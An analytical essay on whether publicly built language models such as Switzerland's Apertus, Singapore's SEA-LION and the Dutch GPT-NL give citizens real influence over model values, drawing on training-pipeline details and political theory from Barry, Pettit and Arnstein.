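# Whether Publicly Built Language Models Give Citizens Real Influence over Model Values

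## Publicly built language models and where their values come from

A publicly built language model is one that a public body, a publicly funded institute or an open non-commercial consortium has trained or adapted. A current example is Switzerland's Apertus, which two federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, built with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. The reasons builders give for such models include support for small languages, control over data, independence from foreign suppliers and the values the models will have. Imanol Schlag, co-lead of Apertus, warns in his 2026 slides *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* that a country which buys its AI abroad lets foreigners determine how it behaves, because "whoever trains the model decides its values and refusals". In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) argue that a Danish national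 model would have a democratic legitimacy that commercial AI cannot claim, but that without principles of its own it would at best adopt the norms of the large providers.

"Values" here means the priorities a model shows when it answers contested questions, refuses requests or weighs competing aims. Schlag's sentence is about trainers. It applies to citizens only if they have some influence over the trainer, which depends on institutions, and if the trainer controls how the model answers, which is a technical question. The sentence is roughly right about the trainer's control but too simple, since much of what shapes a public model's answers comes from other people's text and other companies' models.

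### What a language model is

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write an answer, a program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The function depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. The largest version of Apertus has 70 billion of them.

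A language model has values only in the sense that it gives some answers to a contested question, such as one about taxes or abortion, more often than others, and researchers measure its values that way. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's value on a topic as the three average probabilities that its answers support, are neutral on, or oppose the thing in question.

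A language model asked whether a country should ban the full-face veil in public places could argue for the ban, argue against it, set out both sides or decline to answer. Its builder influences the response first in pretraining, when the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, and then in post-training, which shapes how it answers people. Whoever runs the finished model can change the response again.

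### Choosing and filtering the text

What a model can write about the veil depends first on its pretraining text, which includes court rulings, newspaper columns, theology and insults in comment threads. The builder decides which text to keep. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on Apertus, describes a corpus of 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, mostly from the web, and several filters. One filter removed pages from sites that had asked AI crawlers to stay away, and applied those requests retroactively to copies from as early as 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. If a newspaper blocks AI crawlers, the filter therefore also removes its old editorials on the veil.

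Another filter was meant to remove toxic text. The team trained classifiers for nine languages on examples labelled for religious bias, among other things, and dropped the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language. This filter would probably remove a tirade against Muslims, and it might also remove a heated but serious column in favour of the ban or an angry reply to it. Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, is not one of the nine, so Romansh text entered the training data without this filter.

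It is hard to say how much such choices affect a model's politics, but *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence. The study covered three models with public training data (Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia) and eight policy issues, including migration. For each issue, the researchers scored a dataset as (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of documents supporting a policy and O the number opposing it. They scored the models on 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, giving each statement to a model 2,160 times in varying forms. The leanings of the data and the models were strongly correlated, at 0.88 on average, and in most cases they already matched after pretraining alone.

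The finding about curation matters more for a public builder. The four pretraining corpora were filtered differently but leaned in the same direction on all eight issues, though curation changed how strongly a corpus leaned on some issues. A national team that starts from the same web crawls should probably expect much the same political leanings at the start. The evidence is limited because each correlation rests on only eight points, all the text was English, and a correlation cannot prove that changing the data would change the model. The study also did not test the effect of filtering a corpus with a political aim.

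### Example answers

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the builder collects questions with good answers and adjusts the model's weights to make similar answers more likely. If the examples on religion and the state lay out both sides, the model will tend to do the same when asked about the veil.

Most of a model's values seem to come from this stage. Bhatia and colleagues trained small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on popular sets of examples and, at intervals, asked them 550 contested questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" In the smallest Llama model, a set called WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training. A set called Alpaca barely changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration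 by 0.15. Both sets were built to teach models to follow instructions, and their effects on views about immigration were unplanned.

WildChat consists of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and Bhatia and colleagues suspect that its neutrality comes from the habitual caution of GPT-3.5. Almost 299,000 of Apertus's roughly 4.2 million example answers come from WildChat, while only 226 deal with the Swiss AI Charter, the project's written principles. The caution that OpenAI trained into a commercial chatbot may therefore influence how a Swiss public model handles a question about the veil. The extent of any influence is a guess, as WildChat makes up only about 7% of the mixture. The Apertus team filtered out names such as "OpenAI" and "Anthropic", but a keyword search cannot find a stance adopted from another model if the text doesn't name its source.

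### Preference training and written constitutions

In preference training, the builder gathers several answers to the same question, has people or another model score them, and adjusts the model's weights to favour the answers with better scores. Bhatia and colleagues found that this hardly changes a model's values when the usual datasets are used, because the better and worse answers in a pair tend to differ in style and length while taking the same position. For example, a model doesn't learn which position to take on the veil from two balanced answers, one wordier than the other.

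The results changed when the researchers built 9,453 pairs whose answers openly disagreed. Direct preference optimization, a common algorithm, raised support for immigration by 0.53 where the example answers had already leaned that way. Against that lean, it moved the model only part of the way. An older algorithm, which penalises departures from the starting model, hardly moved it at all. To instil a chosen value through preference training, a builder therefore needs data that disagree about that value and a suitable algorithm. The models tested had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently.

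A written constitution, or charter, is a list of principles from which the builder can derive both the example answers and the scores. In the original method, as Beltoft and colleagues summarise it, the model first learns from answers that an AI has revised against excerpts of the text. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and a score based on the constitution takes the place of human ratings. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a newer version in three steps:

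1. The model trains on artificial documents that describe the constitution's rules in various settings.
2. It trains on example answers that another model wrote with the constitution in view. The constitution itself is missing from the training examples, so that the model comes to answer in the same way without seeing it.
3. It goes through reinforcement learning, in which an AI judge checks each answer against the constitution.

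Companies work in a similar way. Anthropic uses its constitution at several stages of training its Claude models, and has Claude itself produce documents, conversations, answers and rankings based on it.

Written principles appeal to a public builder because a parliament could debate two pages of them, but not four million example answers. Beltoft and colleagues emphasise that people can read, cite and argue with a constitution, whereas ratings leave the values unstated. They also say that they assume the training works and set its problems aside. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match its constitution.

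The training of Apertus left some interpretation of its charter to an AI judge. An AI classifier picked out the controversial training questions, and the team added more from two existing datasets, for a total of about 73,000. The judge, Qwen3-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored answers to these questions from 1 to 9 against the charter. The veil question would probably have ended up in this set, though the classifier agreed with human labels only 73% of the time. The charter separates "defending fundamental rights" from taking contested partisan positions, and people who disagree about a veil ban disagree about which of these it involves. The score for an answer about the ban therefore depends on how Qwen3-32B applies the clause.

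Schlag says this training uses no direct human feedback, but that may change. According to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026), the Apertus researchers are to receive voluntary feedback from users of Lumo, Proton's AI assistant. Because these people chose both to use Lumo and to give feedback, they don't represent the Swiss public as a whole.

### The system prompt and changes by deployers

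A system prompt is text that a chatbot's operator places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The one that Hernández-Cano and colleagues recommend for Apertus includes a summary of the charter, with instructions to present information neutrally and acknowledge several viewpoints. With this prompt, Apertus should more often produce a survey of arguments in response to the veil question. But an operator can delete the prompt, or write that the assistant defends secularism or never discusses religion.

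Deployers can also retrain the model. The Apertus community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derivative versions, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026). For one of these versions, AI Singapore's SEA-LION project adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages. Search tools also influence a model's answers. When the Zurich agency Liip tried Apertus in a chatbot that answers residents' questions, the chatbot got the city's population wrong, partly because the search software had failed to fetch the newest source. On a question about the veil, the same software would determine whether the model receives a court ruling or a party's leaflet.

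### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

How far outsiders can follow or alter any of this depends on what the builder publishes. The maker of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights private, and outsiders can only question the model. Builders of open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, publish the weights, so anyone with the hardware can run the model and retrain it to answer the veil question differently, but they can mostly only guess where the original answer came from. Fully open models, such as Apertus and Olmo (from the American institute Ai2), also come with their training data and code. A critic of Apertus can search the corpus, rerun the toxicity filter on a given article and read the example answers.

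The study by Ceron and colleagues depended on this kind of openness, but only one of the three models it examined, Olmo 3, came with its post-training data and intermediate versions. Anyone may retrain Apertus from scratch with different choices, but the computing power required is a practical limit. Training the largest version took about three months on up to 4,096 graphics processors. Permission to inspect and copy a model also doesn't give anyone a say in what its builders do next.

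### Kinds of public effort

Public bodies take part at different points in this chain, and their control over values differs accordingly.

| Kind | Current example | Builder | What the builder controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | Apertus 1.5 | EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS | Corpus and filters, example answers, charter, choice of AI judge, recommended system prompt |
| Regional or city | Translation model of the canton of Ticino | The canton, adapting Apertus | Fine-tuning for its own task and the terms of use; the rest comes with Apertus |
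| Open consortium | OpenEuroLLM | European research institutions, companies and computing centres | Data and training, as far as the partners agree |
| Public compute | The Alps supercomputer | CSCS | Who gets computing time, and for what |

The canton of Ticino uses its model for administrative documents, especially in its migration office, where accuracy and confidentiality matter more than a model's opinions. BLOOM, which an international group of researchers released in 2022, is an older example of a model built by a consortium. Public compute, computing power that the state owns or pays for, affects models' values only indirectly, through the choice of projects that receive it.

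Many of the models that politicians call "sovereign" do not fit anywhere in this table. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found no accepted definition of the word. It concludes that, in practice, the word describes a model that domestic institutions, often the country's leading technology companies, build with local data and present as an alternative to the dominant foreign ones. Its examples include models from companies in South Korea (Naver's HyperClovaX and LG's Exaone), Thailand (SCBX's Typhoon), France (Mistral) and China (Alibaba). Only one builder on the list, AI Sweden, is a national research centre. Its Nordic model, like Typhoon, started from Meta's Llama 3, so both inherited an American company's pretraining.

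Sovereignty in this sense concerns a country's position towards other countries. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) defines it as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems, and notes that private firms prefer to talk about controlling infrastructure and keeping data in the country. A country can have all of this without giving its citizens any say in how its models answer. A Korean who dislikes HyperClovaX's answer to a contested question can complain to Naver or switch products, which is about as much as a ChatGPT user can do with OpenAI.

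## What real influence over model values means

Citizens have influence over a model's values if the model would have behaved differently had they wanted something else. Suppose most Swiss people want a chatbot to set out both sides of the debate about a veil ban, and Apertus does so. If it would have given the same answer had most of them wanted it to defend the ban or avoid the subject, they got what they wanted without having any influence.

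### Power and luck

The political philosopher Brian Barry separated these two situations in *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?* (1980), whose definitions Lukes and Haglund quote in *Power and Luck* (2005). Barry defines luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the amount by which trying raises that probability. The more opposition a person can overcome, the more power they have. If Mexico's interests happen to match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful.

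To see why the difference matters for language models, suppose a builder will choose balanced answers with a probability of 0.80 if citizens stay silent and 0.85 if they campaign for balance. Those who campaign succeed 85% of the time, but only 5 percentage points of that come from their campaign, and the rest is luck. Now suppose they want the model to take a side instead, which the builder would do with a probability of 0.05 unprompted and 0.10 after a campaign. They are exactly as decisive as before, because campaigning still adds 5 points, but they now fail 90% of the time.

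Political scientists have the same difficulty with governments. Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, points out that ordinary Americans often get the policies they want because their preferences resemble those of the rich, so they may be "coincident beneficiaries" of a policy rather than its cause. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the rich win*, are less pessimistic. They found that the rich and the middle class almost always agree, and that the rich win only slightly more often when they don't. Both sides have to look at the disagreements, because a policy that everyone wanted is no evidence of who caused it. For the same reason, a match between a model's answers and national opinion is weak evidence of public influence. Questions on which the public and the builder disagree, or on which the public has changed its mind, are more informative.

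Lukes and Haglund think that distinguishing power from luck can lead people to overlook a good deal of power. They criticise the political scientist Keith Dowding for calling capitalists "systematically lucky" because governments rarely act against them. They reply that governments hold back partly because their chances of re-election depend on what capitalists do, so capitalists constrain them without having to try. Similarly, if a public institute keeps its model from giving partisan answers because it expects voters to punish the minister who funds it, voters influence the model even if nobody complains. The definition therefore refers to what citizens want rather than what they demand.

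Their other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that powerful actors can shape what people want. A model used by millions of people might do this too. If citizens come to share a model's views after years of using it, their agreement is an effect of the model's values. To test influence fairly, researchers would need to know what citizens wanted before the model affected them, and they will often be unable to find this out.

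### Knowledge, openness and national control

Cultural knowledge makes a model more useful to citizens, but it gives them no say in the model's values. A model can explain Romansh idioms, cantonal holidays and the details of Swiss tenancy law even if its builder alone decides how it answers contested questions.

Transparency and national control make it easier for citizens to influence a model's values, but they don't give citizens a say by themselves either, as Apertus's open data and South Korea's HyperClovaX illustrate. People will struggle to object to a builder's choices if they can't find out about them, and a country's voters and courts can put pressure on a domestic builder.

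### Influence that doesn't depend on goodwill

Barry's definitions concern a single actor. The philosopher Philip Pettit has worked out what it would take for a whole people to control those who govern it. *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (Pettit, 2019) starts with an example. You travel too much at weekends, so you give a friend your passport and tell them to return it only at a week's notice. If you ask for it on a Friday night and the friend refuses, they interfere with you but don't dominate you, because they are using their power on your terms.

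A state cannot take instructions from each citizen separately, and citizens disagree about what the instructions should be. Pettit's solution is that they share control equally. Pettit (2012), in *Democratic control*, a chapter of the book *On the People's Terms*, requires an influence with four properties:

- It is individualized, so that each citizen has a share and can contest decisions.
- It is unconditioned, which means that it doesn't depend on the government's willingness to go along. Pettit relies here on citizens who are ready to resist.
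- It is efficacious, which requires protection from distortion by private lobbies and electoral pressures.
- It pushes the government in a direction that people who accept living with others as equals can accept.

The second property rules out much well-meant public technology. Pettit imagines a committee that governs a state and always decides on grounds that every citizen considers relevant. Citizens would have little to complain about in its decisions, but they could still complain about its power, since nothing forces it to keep deciding that way. A university team that consults widely and writes a thoughtful charter is in the same position if it could ignore the public next year without consequences.

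Pettit also offers a test for citizens on the losing side. If a zoning decision lowers the value of your house, you should be able to regard it as tough luck, like bad weather, and not as the imposition of someone's will. Similarly, a public chatbot might present the case for banning veils to a woman who wears one. She could see this as tough luck if she had the same access as everyone else to the process that set the chatbot's policy, and if she too regarded the reasons for it as relevant. If the policy existed only because a few engineers preferred it, she would have grounds for resentment.

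This standard is demanding because it was made for states, which citizens cannot easily leave. Nobody has to use a national chatbot. The standard applies most strongly where people have no alternative, for instance if a government office uses a model to help decide on their benefits or residence permits.

### Arnstein's ladder

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) provides a more practical scale. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, an American federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, and had seen officials use the word "participation" for very different things. Her ladder has eight rungs, which are applied to language models in the right-hand column below.

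| Rung | Position of citizens | Possible example in a model project |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials use them as a sign of public support | A panel that exists mainly for press releases |
| 2. Therapy | Officials try to correct their attitudes | Workshops to cure the public of its distrust of AI |
| 3. Informing | They learn what officials have decided | A published charter |
| 4. Consultation | They give opinions | A survey about contested answers |
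| 5. Placation | They advise, and officials decide | Two citizens on an advisory board |
| 6. Partnership | They negotiate and share decisions | A joint committee that must agree on changes to the charter |
| 7. Delegated power | They hold most of the seats, or a veto | A charter committee with a citizen majority |
| 8. Citizen control | They run the programme | A citizens' cooperative that hires the developers |

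Arnstein counts only the top three rungs as citizen power. She calls the bottom two non-participation and the middle three tokenism, because citizens on those rungs may be heard but cannot make anyone act on what they say. She classes Philadelphia as a partnership. A residents' organisation there obtained five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for its work and staff, and a rule that no plan could go to the city council before the two sides had settled their differences. In New Haven, residents held eleven of twenty-one seats and received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant, which Arnstein classes as delegated power. Only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared power to a significant degree, and all but one of those did so because angry residents demanded it.

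Consultation often went wrong because officials chose the questions. Repeated surveys found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the women didn't know what else they could ask for. Arnstein suspects they would have ranked playgrounds lower had they known free health insurance was possible. A survey about a chatbot's tone could mislead in the same way if people don't know they could also ask for different training data or a different AI judge.

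But consultation sometimes changes a decision. In Denver, planners wanted to teach residents to be better consumers because local shops overcharged them. Residents explained that the shops also gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The residents had influence on that occasion by the counterfactual definition, but they had no assurance of having it the next time. Arnstein's ladder ranks the guarantees that citizens have, so citizens on a low rung can still get a good result if officials happen to listen.

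Most attempts to involve the public in shaping language models give people little power over the result. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) reviews five projects that gathered values or preferences from a wider range of people, and judges all of them consultative. In one, about 1,000 Americans contributed to an alternative version of Anthropic's constitution. According to the paper, Anthropic adopted only one of the principles the participants had voted for.

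In their proposal for a Danish constitution, Beltoft and colleagues also class citizens' suggestions as tokenism, and they add a committee of citizens and developers with real authority. They simulated a 50-member committee, varying the number of malicious citizens and the developers' share of the seats. When at least three quarters of the citizens were malicious, only 58% of the constitution's provisions were harmless in a typical run where developers held half the seats, compared with 100% where they held three quarters.

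Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that the safer arrangement reduces citizens' power. On Arnstein's ladder, it would probably move them from partnership down to placation. The simulation assumes that no developer acts in bad faith, so it cannot show that developers deserve their seats. In Pettit's terms, the arrangement protects the constitution from citizens by giving power to developers, whom citizens cannot control.

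### The case for a right to take part

All this assumes that citizens should have influence over AI. In *The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue that people have a right to shape and govern the AI systems that affect them, not just use them. They treat AI as infrastructure, like a city's streets or schools, and give four arguments.

The argument from democratic legitimacy is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and AI now affects who gets a loan or a university place. This is persuasive for systems that make decisions about people, but less so for a chatbot people can ignore. The argument from social justice is that models trained on large datasets tend to miss the values of minorities, so minorities need a place in the process. If so, a simple majority vote would not be enough.

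The other two arguments have awkward consequences for national models. One is that people's ability to form their own views is at risk if a few organisations control the systems that filter information. A government that decides how the country's main chatbot discusses politics could be one of those organisations. The other is that people collectively produce the data models learn from, so they should share in governing it. But most of the people who wrote Apertus's training text are not Swiss, and by this argument they have as good a claim as Swiss citizens do.

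Mushkani and colleagues adapt Arnstein's ladder into four tiers: people as consumers, control by private organisations, control by government and control by citizens. They rank government control below citizen control because officials may overlook local knowledge or pursue their own aims. They concede that citizen control requires expertise, strong institutions and ways to settle conflicts. Their argument supports public involvement in AI, but a state that builds a model hasn't necessarily provided that involvement.

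### The argument in five conditions

The claim that a publicly built model gives citizens real influence over model values can be written as an argument with five premises:

1. **Accountability:** those who set the model's values must answer to citizens.
2. **Voice:** what citizens say can change what those people decide.
3. **Transmission:** the decisions show in the trained model's behaviour.
4. **Reach:** enough people use the model, directly or through services, for its values to matter.
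5. **Continuity:** money and computing power last long enough for citizens to revise their choices.

Citizens have real influence if all five conditions hold. The first three connect what citizens want to what the model does. The other two, reach and continuity, matter because citizens could otherwise have complete control over a model that affects nobody, or that shuts down before they can correct a mistake.

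Officials who are accountable to citizens must still guess what they want if citizens have no voice. A minister may fear the voters and not know how they want a chatbot to discuss assisted dying. When citizens have a voice but can't hold officials accountable, their influence depends on goodwill, as with the suggestions in Denver. Voice and accountability can each make up for some weakness in the other. A binding referendum requires less trust in officials, and officials who expect a close election have a reason to find out what people think. However, someone must still be able to make the builder carry out the referendum's result.

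Transmission is harder to replace. If training fails to turn a charter into behaviour, a better debate about the charter will not help, though an operator might correct some answers through the system prompt. Continuity matters because people change their minds and new questions arise. If funding ends, open weights let another organisation continue the work, provided it can pay.

Weaknesses in these conditions multiply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a change in public opinion has a 50% chance of changing the builder's decision, that a changed decision has a 60% chance of changing the model's answers, and that 5% of the country's conversations with AI involve this model. The expected effect is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.05, or 1.5%, of those conversations. Perfect accountability and voice would raise this to 3%, while ten times as many users would instead raise it to 15%. A strong condition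 can offset a weak one, but not one that is zero, and improving the process has little effect if hardly anyone uses the model. The calculation is crude because it counts all conversations equally, and a model with few users may matter a great deal if one of them is the migration office.

### Five test cases

If a country's people are happy with the answers of an American company's chatbot, they are lucky, in Barry's sense. If the company changed its policy or the people changed their minds, they could do little except switch to another product. Their satisfaction isn't influence, but it is worth something, and a government might reasonably decide not to spend money on replacing the chatbot.

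If a ministry runs a model and changes its answers whenever the elected minister tells it to, citizens have some influence, because a different election result could lead to a different model. But that influence is limited. Few people will choose a party for its chatbot policy, and between elections the minister can impose personal views on a system meant for everyone. The more closely the ministry follows the minister's orders, the more citizens' influence depends on whether voters, courts and parliament can control the minister.

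A third government holds a binding public vote on what to call its model. Voters decide the name but have no power over the model's values. Influence is always over something in particular, and a high turnout doesn't show that the important questions were on the ballot. Arnstein describes a meeting in New Haven where officials asked residents to raise their hands if they favoured a health clinic, which an observer compared to asking who favours motherhood.

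The fourth model faithfully follows a charter written by a representative assembly, but nobody uses it. It meets the counterfactual definition, since it would have answered differently if citizens had wanted something else, yet the answers people read come from other models. The assembly might still have an indirect effect, for example if a company copied the charter, but citizens would then depend on the company's goodwill again.

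Finally, a builder can publish a model's weights and let any group retrain them. Peter and Devlin say that open weights are part of what makes it possible to adapt models to particular communities. A group with money and skilled people gains real power over its own version. Everyone else still has to use versions made by others, and no one gains any power over the original. Pettit similarly says that the freedom to leave a state that dominates you is of little use if every state you could enter would dominate you too. Open weights would give ordinary citizens influence if they could join a group that retrains models and answers to its members.

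### Whether elections are enough

A defender of the ministry's model could say that elected government already gives citizens all the influence they need. Voters don't write school curricula or drug regulations either, yet few people conclude that voters have no influence over them. Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued similarly about Model Cities that city councils already represented the community, so residents did not need control of their own.

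Adam Walinsky replied with the example of Bedford-Stuyvesant, a poor part of New York with 450,000 people, as many as Cincinnati. It had a single high school, received no urban renewal money for years, and needed a lawsuit to get its first member of Congress in 1968. Its people could vote, but the rest of the city outnumbered them. According to the think tank IEET, in Pettit's theory this is the problem of the "sticky minority", a group that the majority repeatedly outvotes. Speakers of a small language could be in this position if a national majority decided how a model discusses their history.

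Elections can also fail majorities. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, imagines a country where anyone may stand for office but only members of a privileged class do, and they all hold the same views on policy. Voters can remove any politician, but the replacement will hold those views too. Something similar could easily happen with model values if every party leaves them to the same small circle of experts.

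Citizens don't need an assembly for every clause of a charter, and an elected government that takes an interest in the model may represent them better than a few hundred volunteers. But elections mainly provide accountability. They give citizens a voice only if the parties offer different policies on the model or citizens can contest decisions between elections. Elections also don't guarantee that the training works or that anyone uses the model.

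### Whether a divided people has values to pass on

The other objection is that "what citizens want" may not exist. Suppose that a country has to choose how its model responds to the veil question, and that its citizens fall into three groups of equal size:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Set out both sides | Decline to answer | Argue against a ban |
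| B | Decline to answer | Argue against a ban | Set out both sides |
| C | Argue against a ban | Set out both sides | Decline to answer |

Two thirds of the citizens prefer setting out both sides to declining, two thirds prefer declining to arguing against a ban, and two thirds prefer arguing against a ban to setting out both sides. Whichever of the three the model does, a majority would prefer one of the others. This is Condorcet's paradox, and no voting rule removes the underlying difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can satisfy five plausible-looking requirements.

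The problem is likely to be worse for a whole charter, which covers dozens of subjects, than for a single question. If people disagree only about how often a model should refuse requests, and each prefers policies closer to their own ideal, the middle voter's ideal beats every alternative in a majority vote. Ingham explains that this result almost never holds when the options differ in several respects and people are inclined to compromise, because some majority can nearly always find a trade that its members prefer.

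Voting clause by clause has another defect, which Pettit calls the discursive dilemma. One of three voters might want a model to answer both medical and legal questions, the second only medical ones, and the third only legal ones. A majority would then support answering each kind of question, so the vote would produce a model that answers both, which a majority opposes.

The political scientist William Riker concluded from such paradoxes that the popular will is an empty idea, and that elections only let voters remove officials. Ingham argues instead that if a policy needs the consent of a majority of citizens, the procedure gives any majority the power to block any proposal, whether or not the people as a whole have a will. Ingham's *Rule by Multiple Majorities* makes the general claim that several overlapping majorities can have control at the same time. Ingham's *Social Choice and Popular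 Control* gives a formal model in which majorities control elected politicians even though every policy would lose to some alternative.

This suggests that the definition need not assume that citizens all want the same thing. It is enough that different groups of citizens, if large enough, could change how the model behaves through procedures open to everyone. Those who lose should be able to try again, which is another reason for continuity.

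A model can also describe several positions instead of giving everyone a single verdict, and Beltoft and colleagues suggest marking some provisions of a constitution as contested. But this doesn't settle all of the disagreement. Group B in the table objects to setting out both sides, and someone still has to decide which questions the model should treat as open.

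## Who decides in government, city and university models

Swiss voters elect the parliament that funds EPFL and ETH Zurich, so they indirectly employ the people who built Apertus. But accountability, the first of the five conditions, specifically requires those people to answer to citizens for the values they give the model.

### From the voter to the training team

Publicly built models are usually funded in the same way. Voters elect a parliament, which allocates money to a ministry or research funder. The funder passes the money to an institute for a stated purpose, and the institute assigns a team to do the work. Someone in this process must decide how the model should respond when a user asks about, for example, a veil ban.

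Parliament is unlikely to decide a public model's values, because the model is a small item in a large budget. The ministry usually wants independence from foreign suppliers, support for the national language or help for industry, and none of these aims determines how the model should answer. The institute's directors worry about the law, the timetable and their reputation. The decision therefore falls to a researcher, who makes it by drafting a charter clause, choosing an AI judge or picking example answers. If the team starts from a commercial model or pays a company to write the examples, outsiders may already have decided much of how the model answers.

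Drug regulators also have delegated powers, but the law lists what they must consider, they publish their reasons, and companies or patients can take them to court. Public model projects rarely have equivalent checks. If nobody higher up has given the team instructions about values, it can't be found in breach of them. A minister could dismiss a director for overspending but would struggle to explain why a model's one-sided answer about veils was misconduct.

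Control lies in different places in five current national programmes:

| Programme | Who funds or controls it | Who settles the model's behaviour | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Government and parliament, through the board of the federal universities | Researchers, using their written charter | Weights, data, code and charter |
| SEA-LION (Singapore) | A research foundation in the Prime Minister's Office | AI Singapore, after the makers of the starting model | Weights and test results |
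| GPT-NL (Netherlands) | Economics ministry as funder, with the interior ministry leading trials | Three public-sector organisations and a company's annotators | Code, technical reports and part of the data; weights under licence |
| TAIDE (Taiwan) | National Science and Technology Council | The council's project team, after the makers of the starting model | Weights and a list of data sources |
| National model contest (South Korea) | Ministry of Science and ICT | The competing companies | Weights, scoring rules and some of the scores |

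None of the five appears to give citizens a formal way to challenge the model's values. Administrative law offers a partial remedy. If an office uses a model to help refuse a residence permit, the applicant can generally appeal and a court may overturn the refusal, but the model would keep answering as before.

### Switzerland, Singapore and Taiwan

Apertus has a clear formal line of authority. The Swiss government appoints the ETH Board, which supervises the two universities that developed the model, and sets the board's four-year goals. Parliament approves the money. But the constitution protects academic freedom, so politicians cannot simply direct a research project. Their authority is weakest over the model's charter and training data.

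The Swiss AI Initiative, which runs the project, promises in *Open weights, open data, open science* that the alignment principles are "documented and reproducible", like the data and the code. A newspaper can therefore ask the researchers to defend a clause of the charter, but it has no power to make them change it.

Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*, describes feedback from Lumo's users as the first the researchers can get from real-world use. EPFL's AI centre lists a citizens' assembly on AI among its projects. The researchers still decide what to do with the feedback and the assembly's results unless someone outside the team can require them to act.

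Singapore's SEA-LION is closer to the head of government. It belongs to AI Singapore, a national programme hosted by the National University of Singapore. The National Research Foundation, which is part of the Prime Minister's Office, funds the programme. However, AI Singapore has built many versions of SEA-LION on other developers' open models, such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Its staff decide what to add for the region's languages and cultures, but much of the models' other behaviour comes from companies that Singapore's government has no authority over.

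AI Singapore built SEA-LION for speakers of Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and several other languages of the region, most of whom cannot vote in Singapore. In Indonesia, the telecoms company Indosat is building a model called Sahabat AI. Gordon (2026), in *'Sovereign AI' is really about having a choice*, gives it as an example of AI for languages that the big developers neglect. Early versions of Sahabat AI were built on SEA-LION, which had itself been built on Google's Gemma. An Indonesian who objected to one of its answers would have to find out whether the answer came from Indosat, AI Singapore or Google, and would have no vote over any of them.

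Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council, a ministry-level body, leads TAIDE, which has used Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma as starting points. Taiwan started the project in 2023, partly out of concern that models trained on text from China would repeat Beijing's view of Taiwan. That October, researchers at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, released a small model, separate from TAIDE, that did so by accident. It gave the national day as 1 October, which is China's, and named Xi Jinping as the country's leader. The researchers had built it by fine-tuning Llama 2, partly on examples from China. The academy withdrew the model within days, after a public outcry.

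This may be the clearest case so far of citizens correcting a public model without an appeals procedure. Public outcry worked because the mistake was obvious to almost everyone in Taiwan and because the academy had a reputation to protect. It would do less for a small minority, since few other people would notice a mistake about that group's history. Outcry also comes only after a model has made a mistake, and it is better at getting the model withdrawn than at deciding how the next one should behave.

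### The Dutch model and its Content Board

TNO, a public applied research organisation, is building the Dutch model GPT-NL with SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. *GPT‑NL*, TNO's official description of the model, has a section headed "Publicly funded, publicly accountable", which is about the grant from the economics ministry. According to Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026), the interior ministry is leading the work, and the forensic institute belongs to the justice ministry. A member of parliament who disliked the model's answers could question three ministers, and each might reasonably refer the matter to another.

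People much lower down make the decisions that affect values. About 25 people in several organisations work on GPT-NL, according to TNO's progress report *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026). *System Architecture Document* (De Oliveira Filho, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025), an account of the training, describes about 15,000 Dutch example answers that annotators at one independent company wrote, following detailed instructions. The team also considered 17,799 examples from Goeievraag.nl, a Dutch question-and-answer forum. The two Dutch sets made up about 8% of the 409,083 examples under consideration, and most of the rest were in English. The model will therefore have to learn what a Dutch user considers a balanced answer about veils from the annotators' answers, the forum and its pretraining data.

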